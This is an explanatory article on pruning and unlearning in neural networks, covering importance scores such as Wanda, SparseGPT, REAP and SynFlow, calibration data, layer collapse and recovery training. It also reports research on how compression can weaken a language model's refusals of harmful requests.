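# Pruning and unlearning in AI models: removing parts without removing safe behaviour

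## How parts of a trained model are scored and removed

Pruning and unlearning both remove something from a trained neural network. Pruning sets some of the network's numbers to zero, or deletes larger pieces of it, usually to save memory or time. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Both may also remove part of what made the model behave safely.

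A large language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its weights, often billions of them, are the numbers that training adjusts. Each weight multiplies one input, and a neuron adds many such products into one output. Neurons are arranged in layers, and text passes through the layers in order. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Most recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, split the feed-forward network into many parallel subnetworks called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a small network called the router sends each token to a few of the experts (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026, *SafeStart*). Qwen3-30B-A3B,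 for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses 8 of them per token. Here, "component" means any removable part, from a single weight to a whole layer, including a direction in a weight matrix, which is a pattern spread over many weights.

A model trained only to predict text will try to answer almost anything, so developers give it safety training, which uses example answers and human or AI ratings to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program, is called over-refusal. Researchers measure refusal with the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers (many papers call it the attack success rate). This rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero.

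Refusal is not necessarily handled by a separate part of the model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for steps to commit fraud. To refuse, a model has to understand the request, recognise that it is harmful and write a suitable reply, and much of this is ordinary language ability.

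### Who prunes, and who unlearns

Most pruning is done to make models cheaper to run. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) puts the memory for a model with 175 billion weights at 320 gigabytes or more, so running one at the time took at least five of Nvidia's large A100 chips. Groups also prune to get a model for one language or one kind of machine. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, describes a Polish model that its developers shrank by pruning. Another reason to prune applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few experts for each token. The computer still has to store all the experts, which is a problem for anyone with a single consumer machine.

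Quantization, the main alternative to pruning, can shrink a model with less damage. It keeps every weight but stores it with fewer digits. Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, tested both methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Removing experts until the model was 19% smaller raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 28.5%. Quantizing it to about 4 bits per weight made it 69.5% smaller and raised perplexity by only 0.7%. Pruning looked less damaging on actual tasks, where the pruned model kept about 97% of the original's average score. Quantizing the pruned model lowered the score by less than one further point. So people mostly seem to add pruning when a quantized model is still too big or too slow.

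Fewer people use unlearning than pruning. Developers who publish a model's weights have more reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, because they can't filter what people ask it the way a company running a model on its own servers can. Others want to remove personal data or copyrighted text. Most unlearning methods train the model further instead of deleting parts of it, but some use the same scores as pruning to decide which weights to change.

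### The procedure

Pruning a trained model usually takes five steps.

1. Choose the unit: single weights, neurons, attention heads, layers or experts.
2. Choose calibration data, a sample of text to run through the model while measuring what each unit does.
3. Give every unit an importance score, a number that estimates how much the model's output or its loss would change without that unit. (The loss is the error that training tries to reduce.)
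4. Remove the units with the lowest scores until the model reaches a target sparsity, the share of weights gone.
5. Optionally, run recovery training, a short spell of further training that repairs some of the damage. Some papers call this healing.

The first choice determines whether pruning saves anything in practice. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured several versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

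| Version of the model | Tokens per second | Size on disk | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 41,498 | 14.96 GB | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| Half of all single weights set to zero | 42,337 | 14.96 GB | 40.6 | 19.5 |
| Two in every four weights set to zero | 71,194 | 14.96 GB | 27.6 | 4.4 |
| Half the size, by removing layers, then retrained | 78,606 | 8.46 GB | 60.9 | 30.0 |
| Half the size, by narrowing layers, then retrained | 68,595 | 8.50 GB | 58.0 | 51.6 |

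Zeroing single weights (unstructured pruning) barely changes a model's speed or size, because ordinary software stores a zero and multiplies by it like any other number. The advantage of this method is precision, since the pruner can remove exactly the least useful weights. Frantar and Alistarh describe an image-recognition network where removing 90% of single weights is easy with good methods, but removing more than half of the whole columns without losing accuracy is hard even after long retraining. The same precision makes single weights attractive to researchers studying which parts of a model a behaviour depends on.

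The 2:4 pattern is a compromise in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Recent Nvidia chips can skip these zeros, which explains the 1.7-fold speedup in the table. However, every group of four must lose two weights, even when three or four of them matter.

Deleting neurons, heads or layers (structured pruning) leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any hardware. Removing whole layers gave the fastest model in the table, but after the same retraining it was much weaker at mathematics than the model with narrowed layers. The good MMLU scores in the last two rows depend heavily on that retraining, which von Rad and colleagues estimate at 120 to 140 hours on a large cluster, while the zeroing in the second and third rows took 41 seconds. The table therefore compares whole procedures, including any retraining, more than the types of unit removed.

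In mixture-of-experts models, experts are convenient to remove because each is a self-contained block. Removing them saves memory but little computation, because the router still selects the same number of experts for each token, from a smaller set.

### Three scores

The oldest common score is the size of the weight itself:

score = |w|

Magnitude pruning needs no data and almost no computing, and it worked well on smaller networks for years. On large language models, it fails when only a small share of the weights is removed. Frantar and Alistarh found that on OPT-175B, a 175-billion-weight model, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to the removal of 10% of the weights, and the model collapsed beyond 30%.

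A second score asks about the loss. Imagine a switch on each connection, set to 1 when the connection is on and 0 when it is off. Turning off one switch at a time and measuring the loss would give exact answers, but it takes one run of the model per weight. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, replaced this with the slope of the loss as each switch starts to move away from 1. One forward and one backward pass through the network give that slope for all weights together, and by the chain rule it equals the weight times its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the weight:

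score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

In a made-up example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.04, so the smaller weight is kept. Lee and colleagues designed the score for untrained networks, but it can also be applied to trained ones. Wei and colleagues used it on Llama 2 chat models, with the negative log-probability of a given response to a given prompt as the loss. They took the absolute value for each example before averaging, because gradients from different examples point in different directions in a trained model. Averaging first would largely cancel them out and give low scores to weights that matter for individual examples.

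The SNIP score is a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the loss changes linearly as a weight goes from its current value to zero, when the real loss may curve. It also scores each weight as if it were the only one removed, although pruning removes millions at once.

The third score, Wanda, looks at the output of each layer and needs no gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, start from a neuron with two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight. But if the input on the smaller weight is much the larger of the two, the smaller weight contributes more to y, and the other one should go. This is no rare case in language models. From about 6 billion weights upwards, a handful of internal features take values around 100 times larger than the rest, and a model that loses them predicts text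 much worse. Wanda's score is therefore

score = |w| × ‖x‖

where ‖x‖, the norm of the input, sums up how large that input was over the calibration text: square its value at every token, add up the squares, take the square root.

Wanda ranks weights only against others that feed the same neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its inputs. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 when Sun and colleagues ranked weights neuron by neuron, and to 7.95 when they ranked them across a whole layer. Magnitude pruning with its usual layer-wide ranking raised it to 17.29. On seven question-answering and reasoning tasks, average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The loss is smaller in larger models, and LLaMA-65B lost only 0.3 points with Wanda at the same sparsity.

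### What the calibration text leaves out

The input norm in Wanda's formula depends on both the model and the calibration text. If Wanda has to remove one of a neuron's two weights, the choice of calibration text can therefore affect which one it removes.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Input norm on ordinary text | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wanda score on ordinary text | 0.9 | 0.15 |
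| Input norm on harmful requests | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Wanda score on harmful requests | 0.9 | 1.8 |

On ordinary text, weight B scores 0.15 and weight A scores 0.9, so Wanda removes B. Magnitude pruning would do the same. But B's input is small on ordinary text and large when a request is harmful, and B then contributes twice as much to the neuron as A. Calibrating on ordinary text therefore removes the weight that matters most for harmful requests. Ordinary benchmarks would not show the loss, because B contributes very little on ordinary text.

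Pruning still removes B if the calibration text includes only a few harmful requests. If the norms in the table are averages per token (root mean squares) and one token in ten comes from a harmful request, B's input norm rises to about 1.96 and its score to 0.59, still below A's 0.9. Harmful requests have to make up about a quarter of the tokens before pruning keeps B, and it then removes A instead, which damages the neuron on ordinary text. A single ranking cannot serve both purposes with these two weights, which is why Wei and colleagues compute one score on harmful requests with refusals and a separate score on general instructions.

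The choice of calibration data can affect how well a pruned model refuses harmful requests. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used Wanda to remove half the weights from two Llama chat models, calibrating once on general instructions and once on harmful requests that a model had refused. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests with added text designed to defeat refusal. Llama 2 complied with 9% before pruning, 13% after pruning calibrated on refusals and 24% after pruning calibrated on general instructions. For Llama 3, the rates were 1%, 4% and 13%. Without the added text, the choice of calibration data made no difference on Llama 2 and a difference of three percentage points on Llama 3. With only 100 prompts, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

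The same thing happens to abilities unrelated to safety, and the evidence there is stronger. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the weights it keeps. When calibrated on C4, a large collection of web text and the default choice, the pruned model kept 60.7% of its score on general tasks but only 0.4% on programming. When calibrated on an equal mixture of general, commonsense, programming and mathematics text, it kept 59.7% on general tasks and 52.3% on programming. Researchers have usually relied on commonsense tests, and on two of these, the scores from four choices of calibration data were within 2.85 points of each other.

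The choice between C4 and the mixture matters less when fewer weights are removed. The gap between them, averaged over all four kinds of ability, was under five points at 30% sparsity and nearly nineteen at 60%.

Adding more calibration text of the same kind helps little, and what the text covers seems to matter far more. Sun and colleagues normally used 128 sequences, but using just one raised Wanda's perplexity only from 7.26 to 7.66. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) also reports that, when removing experts, using more than a small number of sequences did not consistently give a better model.

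### Adjusting the weights that stay

Magnitude pruning and Wanda delete weights and leave the rest alone. SparseGPT goes on to change the survivors so that they make up for what went. Its target is local. For each layer, with weight matrix W and calibration inputs X, it looks for a set of weights to keep and new values Ŵ for them that make the layer's output as close as possible to the old one:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², with a chosen share of Ŵ equal to zero

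Finding the best weights to drop and the best new values together is out of reach for layers of this size, so SparseGPT approximates. It builds on a result from the early 1990s, the Optimal Brain Surgeon, which gives the best correction after the removal of one weight. Let H = XXᵀ, a table of how strongly the layer's inputs vary together. Removing weight m then adds an error of

w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

and the best response is to shift each remaining weight in proportion to its entry in column m of H⁻¹. The idea behind the formula is simple. If two inputs always carry the same value, a neuron can lose the weight on one of them at no cost, provided the weight on the other grows by the same amount. Where an input resembles no other, no neighbour can take over, and removal costs more.

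SparseGPT works through the weight matrix column by column. It uses the error formula to choose which weights to drop, 128 columns at a time, and after each removal it corrects only the weights further to the right. This restriction lets all rows of the matrix share one series of calculations, which makes the method feasible on very large models. Frantar and Alistarh pruned two models of about 175 billion weights in under four and a half hours each on a single GPU, and reached 50 to 60% sparsity with little loss of accuracy.

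Wanda's score is a simplified version of SparseGPT's. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's error formula becomes the square of Wanda's score if one ignores how inputs vary together and keeps only how large each one is. The simplification raises perplexity only slightly at moderate sparsity. With 50% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, perplexity was 7.22 for SparseGPT and 7.26 for Wanda. Computing the scores took 203 seconds for SparseGPT and about half a second for Wanda.

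SparseGPT relies more on the calibration text than Wanda does. Wanda uses the text to choose which weights to delete, while SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the gain from a balanced mixture of calibration text was more than four times larger under SparseGPT than under Wanda. Good calibration data therefore helps more with SparseGPT, and omitting something important from it probably does more harm.

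### Scoring whole experts

One way to choose which experts to remove is to count how often the router selects each one and drop the least used, but this can severely reduce a model's performance. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing half the experts this way from two very large models cut their average scores on programming tests from 63.6% to 1.0% and from 63.1% to 5.6%.

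Their own score, REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning), starts from what happens when an expert disappears. The router gives each chosen expert a gate value, a number between 0 and 1, and the layer adds up the experts' outputs weighted by these gates. If expert j is gone, the router promotes the next expert in line. The error from the swap is at most the gate value of j times the combined size of the two outputs, the lost one and its replacement. Which expert will step in varies from token to token, so REAP uses the part it can know in advance:

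score of expert j = average of (gate value × ‖output of j‖), over the tokens that the router sent to j

REAP averages an expert's contribution only over the tokens routed to it, so a rarely used specialist keeps a high score if it contributes a lot when it runs. An average over all tokens would lower its score. But if no calibration token reaches the expert, REAP has nothing to average. This happens to an expert that runs only on harmful requests when the calibration text consists of code. That gap matters for safety because several groups have found that refusal in mixture-of-experts models depends on a few experts and routers.

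With half the experts removed, REAP did far better than frequency counting on the same two models. Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 63.6% to 61.9% on the programming tests, and Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion weights, fell from 63.1% to 62.4%. Lasby and colleagues call this near-lossless, which is true for code, but on multiple-choice questions Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 75.0% to 69.2% and Kimi-K2 from 78.0% to 64.3%. Code scores dropped more in models smaller than these, by an average of 6.9% at 50% removal.

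Programming data made up much of the calibration text for the large models, which may well be why their programming ability survived best. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated with C4 instead of code, programming accuracy collapsed across the compression methods they compared, and some compressed models scored zero because they no longer wrote coherent text.

How much can be removed depends on the model and the task. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) applied REAP to a model with 512 experts per layer and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Removing a quarter of the experts caused no measurable loss. The pruned model succeeded on 87 of 246 attempts and the full model on 78, a difference well within chance. With only 288 experts kept per layer, the model succeeded on 66. Choosing the 288 by how often they were used lowered this to 58. The best selection of 288 combined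 the two methods by starting from REAP's choice and replacing the least-used experts, and it succeeded on 80.

### Recovery training

Further training can recover some of the accuracy a model loses when weights are removed. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from LLaMA-7B, then trained it on web text while holding the removed weights at zero. Training only a small set of added weights for twelve hours on one GPU raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Training all the remaining weights for three days on four GPUs brought it to 58.2%, compared with 60.0% for the original model.

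After heavier cuts, developers usually use distillation, in which the pruned model learns to imitate the outputs of the unpruned one. They used it on the Polish model and the two retrained models in the table above. Distillation recovers knowledge better than reasoning. After it, the LLaMA-3.1-8B model with layers removed scored within a point of the original on MMLU but stayed 47 points below it on GSM8K.

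Recovery training restores the behaviours that its training text exercises, much as calibration protects the behaviours that its text exercises. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model with some of its layers removed. Before pruning, the model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Recovery training on a mixture that included safety examples reproduced this behaviour, including the over-refusal. Recovery training without safety examples produced a model that refused only 6% of harmless prompts but also only 50% of unsafe ones.

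## Pruning before training and keeping the network connected

Pruning a trained model reduces the computation needed to run it, but not the computation needed to train it. Pruning a network while its weights still have their random starting values would reduce both. Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020) suggested in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* that pruning this early might even let people train networks too large for any existing chip.

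Earlier experiments on "lottery tickets" gave some reason to think a network could be pruned before training. They showed that a large network contains much smaller ones that can reach about the same accuracy when trained alone. But finding these smaller networks meant training the large one first, which cancelled the saving in computation. SNIP, which scores each weight by its size times its gradient, was the first method to choose which weights to keep in an untrained network.

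Pruning can cut every path between a network's input and its output, or leave so few that part of its behaviour fails. Research on pruning untrained networks explains this damage, which trained networks can suffer too. The research therefore matters for safety, even though an untrained network has no safe behaviour to lose. Most of the explanation dates from 2020 and comes from small image classifiers.

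### How a ranking can empty a layer

Wanda removes the same share of each neuron's input weights, so it doesn't empty one layer while sparing another. A global ranking puts the weights of all layers into one list and removes those with the lowest scores. This usually gives better accuracy at the same overall sparsity, probably because some layers can lose more weights without harm than others. But it can also remove every weight in one layer.

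In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) use the term "layer collapse" for pruning that removes all the weights in one layer while removable weights remain elsewhere. If the layers form a single chain, no signal gets from input to output. Gradients can't get through either, so training can't repair the network, and accuracy falls to chance.

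To compare methods, Tanaka and colleagues use the compression ratio, the number of weights before pruning divided by the number after it. A sparsity of 99% is a ratio of 100. For a network with N weights in L layers, the maximal compression is N/L, which leaves one weight per layer, and these weights have to form a path through the network. The critical compression of a method is the highest ratio it can reach without layer collapse. Tanaka and colleagues argue that a method's critical compression should equal the maximal compression, so it should never empty a layer if it could have removed the same number of weights and kept the network trainable.

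None of the existing methods tested met this standard. Random pruning takes the same share from each layer, so the smallest layer is the first to lose all its weights. Magnitude pruning of an untrained network empties the widest layers, because the usual initialisation gives their weights smaller starting values. SNIP empties the layer with the most weights, as does GraSP, which Wang and colleagues proposed.

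### Why large layers get low scores

The explanation for SNIP and GraSP starts from a simpler score:

score = w × ∂R/∂w

R can be any single number computed from the network's output. If R is the loss, this is SNIP's score without the absolute value.

Consider one neuron inside the network. It multiplies each input aₖ by a weight wₖ and adds the products to get z. It then applies an activation function to get its output a. The common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. By the chain rule, the gradient for wₖ is aₖ × ∂R/∂z, so the scores of the neuron's incoming weights add up to

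Σ wₖaₖ × ∂R/∂z = z × ∂R/∂z

On the other side, the neuron sends a through outgoing weights vᵢ to neurons whose own sums are zᵢ. The scores of these weights add up to

Σ vᵢa × ∂R/∂zᵢ = a × ∂R/∂a

With ReLU, the two totals are equal. If z is positive, a = z, so the expressions are the same. If z is negative, a is zero and a small change in z has no effect, so both totals are zero.

Every neuron therefore has the same total score coming in as going out. The outgoing weights of one layer of neurons are the incoming weights of the next, so in a simple fully connected network without biases (constants that neurons add to their sums), every layer of weights has the same total, C. In a layer with Nₗ weights, the average score is

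average score = C / Nₗ

so a layer with a thousand times more weights has an average score a thousand times lower.

The law is exact only for this simple score, not for SNIP, which takes absolute values, or GraSP, which uses second derivatives. It also breaks under batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each neuron's values using averages over a batch of examples. But when Tanaka and colleagues measured SNIP and GraSP scores in VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, average scores were still roughly inversely proportional to layer size, with or without batch normalisation.

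For example, in a hypothetical two-layer network, each layer has a total score of 1, divided equally among its weights.

| | Large layer | Small layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Total score | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each weight | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Weights left after keeping the best 900 in one step | 0 | 900 |
| Weights left after removing a few at a time and rescoring | about 450 | about 450 |

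Every weight in the small layer outranks every weight in the large one, so keeping the top 900 leaves the large layer empty. Keeping 899 weights in the small layer and one in the large layer would have avoided collapse. The network's maximal compression is 1,001,000/2, or 500,500, but the critical compression of one-step pruning is only 1,000, because it collapses once it keeps fewer than 1,001 weights.

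### SynFlow

The last row of the table depends on recomputing the scores after each small cut. When the large layer loses some of its weights, its total score still equals that of the small layer, so each remaining weight has a larger share. Once the large layer is down to about 1,000 weights, its scores match those of the small layer, and the two layers shrink together from then on.

Tanaka and colleagues built this into a method called SynFlow. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in an input made entirely of ones and adds up the outputs. For a fully connected network, this gives

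R = 1ᵀ |W_L| … |W₂| |W₁| 1

where W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices and 1 is a vector of ones. The score is again w × ∂R/∂w, with the absolute values as weights. R is a sum over all paths from input to output, in which each path contributes the product of the weight sizes along it. A weight's score is the part of that sum that comes from paths through it. The calculation uses no training data.

To reach a compression ratio ρ in n rounds, SynFlow keeps this share of the original weights after round k:

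share kept = ρ^(−k/n)

Each round therefore removes the same fraction of the remaining weights. Tanaka and colleagues use 100 rounds. In the two-layer example, ρ is about 1,112, so that fraction is just under 7%. The first round removes about 68,000 weights, all from the large layer.

This provably avoids collapse. Scores are never negative, so emptying a layer means removing weights whose scores add up to at least C. A round that removes scores totalling less than C therefore cannot empty a layer. Pruning the example in one step removes scores totalling 1.1 times C, whereas the first of the 100 rounds removes 0.068 times C.

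The guarantee holds only while every round stays under that limit. On VGG-19, 100 rounds were enough to stay under it for compression ratios up to 1,000. Raising the ratio by equal amounts each round did not keep pruning under the limit. At a target of 1,000, the first round already removes 90% of the weights.

Rescoring helps some methods more than others. Repeating magnitude pruning without training in between gives the same result as pruning once, because the remaining weights keep the same sizes. SNIP improves with repeated scoring, but Tanaka and colleagues found that it still collapsed long before maximal compression.

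### GraSP, and where the methods collapsed

Wang and colleagues object to SNIP for a different reason. They argue that pruning should preserve an untrained network's ability to train, whereas SNIP is designed to keep its loss the same. Keeping the loss the same makes sense for a trained network, but there is little point in doing so when the network does no better than chance.

GraSP (gradient signal preservation) measures this ability by gᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss. To a first approximation, gᵀg says how fast the loss will fall when training starts. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then changing the weights by δ changes gᵀg by about 2δᵀHg. Removing a weight w means changing it by −w, so, leaving out the constant factor of 2, its score is

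score = −w × (Hg)_w

where (Hg)_w is the entry of Hg for that weight. A high score means that removing the weight should make the gradient larger, so GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores, whereas SNIP and SynFlow remove the lowest.

GraSP outperformed SNIP mainly at high sparsity. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the unpruned VGG-19 network reached 74.2% accuracy. With 90% of its weights removed, it reached 72.8% with SNIP and 72.0% with GraSP. With 98% removed, it reached 58.5% with SNIP and 68.9% with GraSP. Wang and colleagues also noticed that at 99% sparsity, SNIP tended to remove nearly all the weights of one layer.

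GraSP postpones layer collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) summarises the earlier results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a similar set of images with ten classes. SNIP failed at a compression ratio of 100 and GraSP at 1,000, while SynFlow still gave better than chance accuracy at 100,000. The exact ratios are uncertain because Tanaka and colleagues first scored SNIP and GraSP with batch normalisation in the wrong mode, which they say made an important difference. In their corrected experiments, SynFlow was consistently the most accurate of the five methods above a ratio of about 32, but SNIP and GraSP were sometimes better below it.

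### What the scores pick out

SynFlow, SNIP and GraSP are each based on a theory about which weights matter. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether the choice of individual weights matters at all. They used four image networks, mostly at moderate sparsities, where magnitude pruning after training does not reduce accuracy.

The main test in "Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization: Why Are We Missing the Mark?" used SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning to choose which weights to prune, then randomly shuffled those choices within each layer. Each layer kept the same number of weights, but not the same ones. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for all four methods. Giving the kept weights new random starting values did not change accuracy. So the useful information in the methods' scores was how much to prune from each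 layer.

Another test removed the weights with the best scores and kept those with the worst. This hurt SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, as expected, but made no difference to GraSP. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that GraSP's scores identify the weights that training needs.

SynFlow also has a flaw of its own, which Frankle and colleagues call neuron collapse. Once a neuron loses an outgoing weight, fewer paths run through its incoming weights. Their scores fall, SynFlow is more likely to remove them in the next round, and this can continue until the whole neuron is gone. In convolutional networks, where the equivalent of a neuron is a channel, the share of channels lost was much higher than with the other methods:

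| Network | Sparsity | SynFlow | SNIP | GraSP | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 73.8% | 31% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | 93.1% | 52% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.5% | 69% | 32% | 14% | under 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.2% | 29% | 7% | 1% | 0% |

Shuffling undid most of this, and at extreme sparsities it made SynFlow more accurate on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18.

Pruning after training worked better than any of these methods. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow matched the unpruned network up to 59% sparsity, while magnitude pruning after training matched it up to 93.1%. This method was also sensitive to which weights were removed. On ResNet-20, it matched the unpruned network up to 73.8% sparsity, but only up to 49% when that choice was shuffled. SNIP also became more accurate and more sensitive to shuffling when Frankle and colleagues applied it partway through training. Individual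 weights seem to take on distinct roles only as the network trains, so a search for the weights behind a particular behaviour needs a trained model.

Tanaka and colleagues replied that SynFlow's purpose is to choose how much to prune from each layer. This is a fair defence of the method at extreme compression, where pruning too much from one layer disconnects the network, but it isn't a reason to trust SynFlow's choice of individual weights at ordinary sparsities.

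Later work found that the shuffling result does not always hold at high sparsity. Vysogorets and Kempe confirmed it for compression ratios between 10 and 100. Beyond 100, however, SNIP and GraSP clearly beat their shuffled versions on LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits. SynFlow beat its shuffled version on VGG-19 from a ratio of about 500.

Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit*, offer a theoretical reason. They prove that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, random and magnitude pruning keep connections evenly across all inputs, while SNIP concentrates them on inputs with large values. They reach the same conclusion for GraSP using an approximation. Concentrating connections this way should help if the large inputs are the informative ones. In their experiments, SNIP's pattern gave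 a better bound on error than random pruning when 20% or 40% of the connections remained, and about the same bound at 70% or more. That fits with shuffling being harmless until the network is quite sparse, although a bound on error is weaker evidence than measured accuracy.

### Effective sparsity

Even without layer collapse, a pruned network can contain weights that do nothing. If a neuron loses all its outgoing weights, its incoming weights remain in the file but can't affect the output. Vysogorets and Kempe define effective sparsity as the share of weights that are either removed or cut off in this way. In their illustration, pruning removes 11 of 21 connections and cuts off 5 of the remaining 10. The ordinary sparsity is 11/21 and the effective sparsity is 16/21, so only 5 connections still work, half the number left after pruning.

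The gap can be much larger. Randomly pruning LeNet-300-100 to a compression ratio of 100 gave an effective ratio of about 1,000. SynFlow leaves almost no gap, because it gives a score of zero to any weight that isn't on a path from input to output and removes it in the next round. Part of SynFlow's advantage came from this difference in counting. On LeNet-300-100, it clearly outperformed SNIP and GraSP at the same ordinary compression ratio but did worse than both at the same effective ratio. The change was smaller on convolutional networks.

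Shuffling can reconnect weights that pruning had cut off, but Frankle and colleagues found that this effect was far too small to explain why shuffling did no harm. At the sparsities in the table above, shuffled networks had at most 0.26% more working weights.

A simple formula can replace the scores if their main use is to set the sparsity of each layer. Vysogorets and Kempe propose removing this share of a layer with Nₗ weights:

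sparsity of the layer = 1 − 1/(F × Nₗ + 1)

The same constant F applies to every layer and sets the overall sparsity. Large layers lose a larger share of their weights, but the formula never removes a whole layer. Keeping 900 weights in the two-layer example would leave about 550 in the large layer and 350 in the small one. With random pruning inside each layer, this formula did about as well as the layer sparsities that SynFlow computes.

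### Checking that a network is connected

Frankle and colleagues give a procedure that finds every cut-off weight in one forward and one backward pass:

1. Make a copy of the network. Set each kept weight to 1 and each removed weight to 0.
2. Feed in an input made entirely of ones.
3. Add up the outputs.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every weight.
5. Count any kept weight with a gradient of zero as removed, because it lies on no path from input to output.

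The copy should have its biases set to zero and its normalisation steps switched off. Otherwise a neuron with no inputs can still send out a constant signal, and the check can miss weights that have lost their link to the input. Very deep networks may need double-precision numbers because the sums grow quickly. If the output sum is zero, the network is disconnected. Listing how many weights each layer has left also helps, because a layer with a single surviving weight passes the check.

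Checking that the network is still connected is less informative for transformers, because a skip connection carries the signal around each attention and feed-forward block. Emptying a block removes its contribution but leaves a path to the output. Common pruning methods for language models, including Wanda and SparseGPT, also normally prune every layer to the same sparsity, which rules out layer collapse at ordinary sparsities.

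### Pruning at initialisation since 2020

Some recent work still prunes untrained networks. *PruneFuse* (2026) prunes a large untrained network to make a small one, then uses the small one to select training data. SynFlow is also still used as a baseline, including in *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026), where 50 rounds did almost as well as 100.

Other researchers prune during training. *CoNNect* (2025) proposes a training penalty designed to keep the network connected as it becomes sparser. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports better results from removing weights gradually, and attributes the weakness of earlier pruning to changes in the weights' importance during training. Networks pruned during training can still collapse. In *DADP* (2026), a VGG-16 network pruned this way ended with 100%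 sparsity and 10% accuracy, which is chance on CIFAR-10. A run with more widely spread starting weights ended at 77.7% sparsity and 83.4% accuracy.

For language models, a trained model is usually a better starting point than random weights. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares small models pruned from a trained Llama model with small models that start from random weights. With the same amount of further training, the pruned models were better, but the advantage disappeared when pruning removed about 81% of the original model.

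### Connected networks that no longer work

Connectivity does not show that a trained behaviour has survived pruning. For example, in *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) trained a small detector that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, one normal and 33 kinds of attack, then removed 80% of the weights in every layer and trained it a little more. The first layer had only 192 weights and kept 38, which cut off 46% of its filters from the input, but the network as a whole was still connected.

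After pruning, the detector's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%, with the damage concentrated in certain types of traffic. Macro-F1, which gives each type equal weight, halved from 0.542 to 0.271, and results got materially worse for 17 of the 34 types. The share of normal traffic flagged as an attack rose from 32% to 82%. The pruned detector would have scored slightly better than the original on a test that measured only whether it caught attacks.

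Keeping the 192 weights and pruning only the rest brought macro-F1 back to 0.529. Pruning by a global ranking of weight size had the same result, and in this trained network it happened to keep most of the first layer. Pruning every layer equally therefore has a risk of its own, because a small layer may have few weights it can lose.

Much of the damage came from the averages stored for batch normalisation, some of which were wrong after pruning and further training. Recomputing them without changing any weights raised macro-F1 to about 0.50. *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025) reports a similar recovery in ResNet-20 with 90% of its weights removed. Accuracy rose from 11.8% to 49.2%, again without retraining the weights. A connectivity check would have found the cut-off filters in Biswas's detector, but not the faulty averages or the types of traffic that the detector could no longer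 recognise.

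## Finding the parts that safe behaviour depends on

A pruned language model can stay connected and still lose its refusals, so it is useful to know which components refusal depends on. A component is safety-critical if removing it weakens safe behaviour much more than general ability. Developers who can identify these components could exempt them from pruning or hold them fixed during further training.

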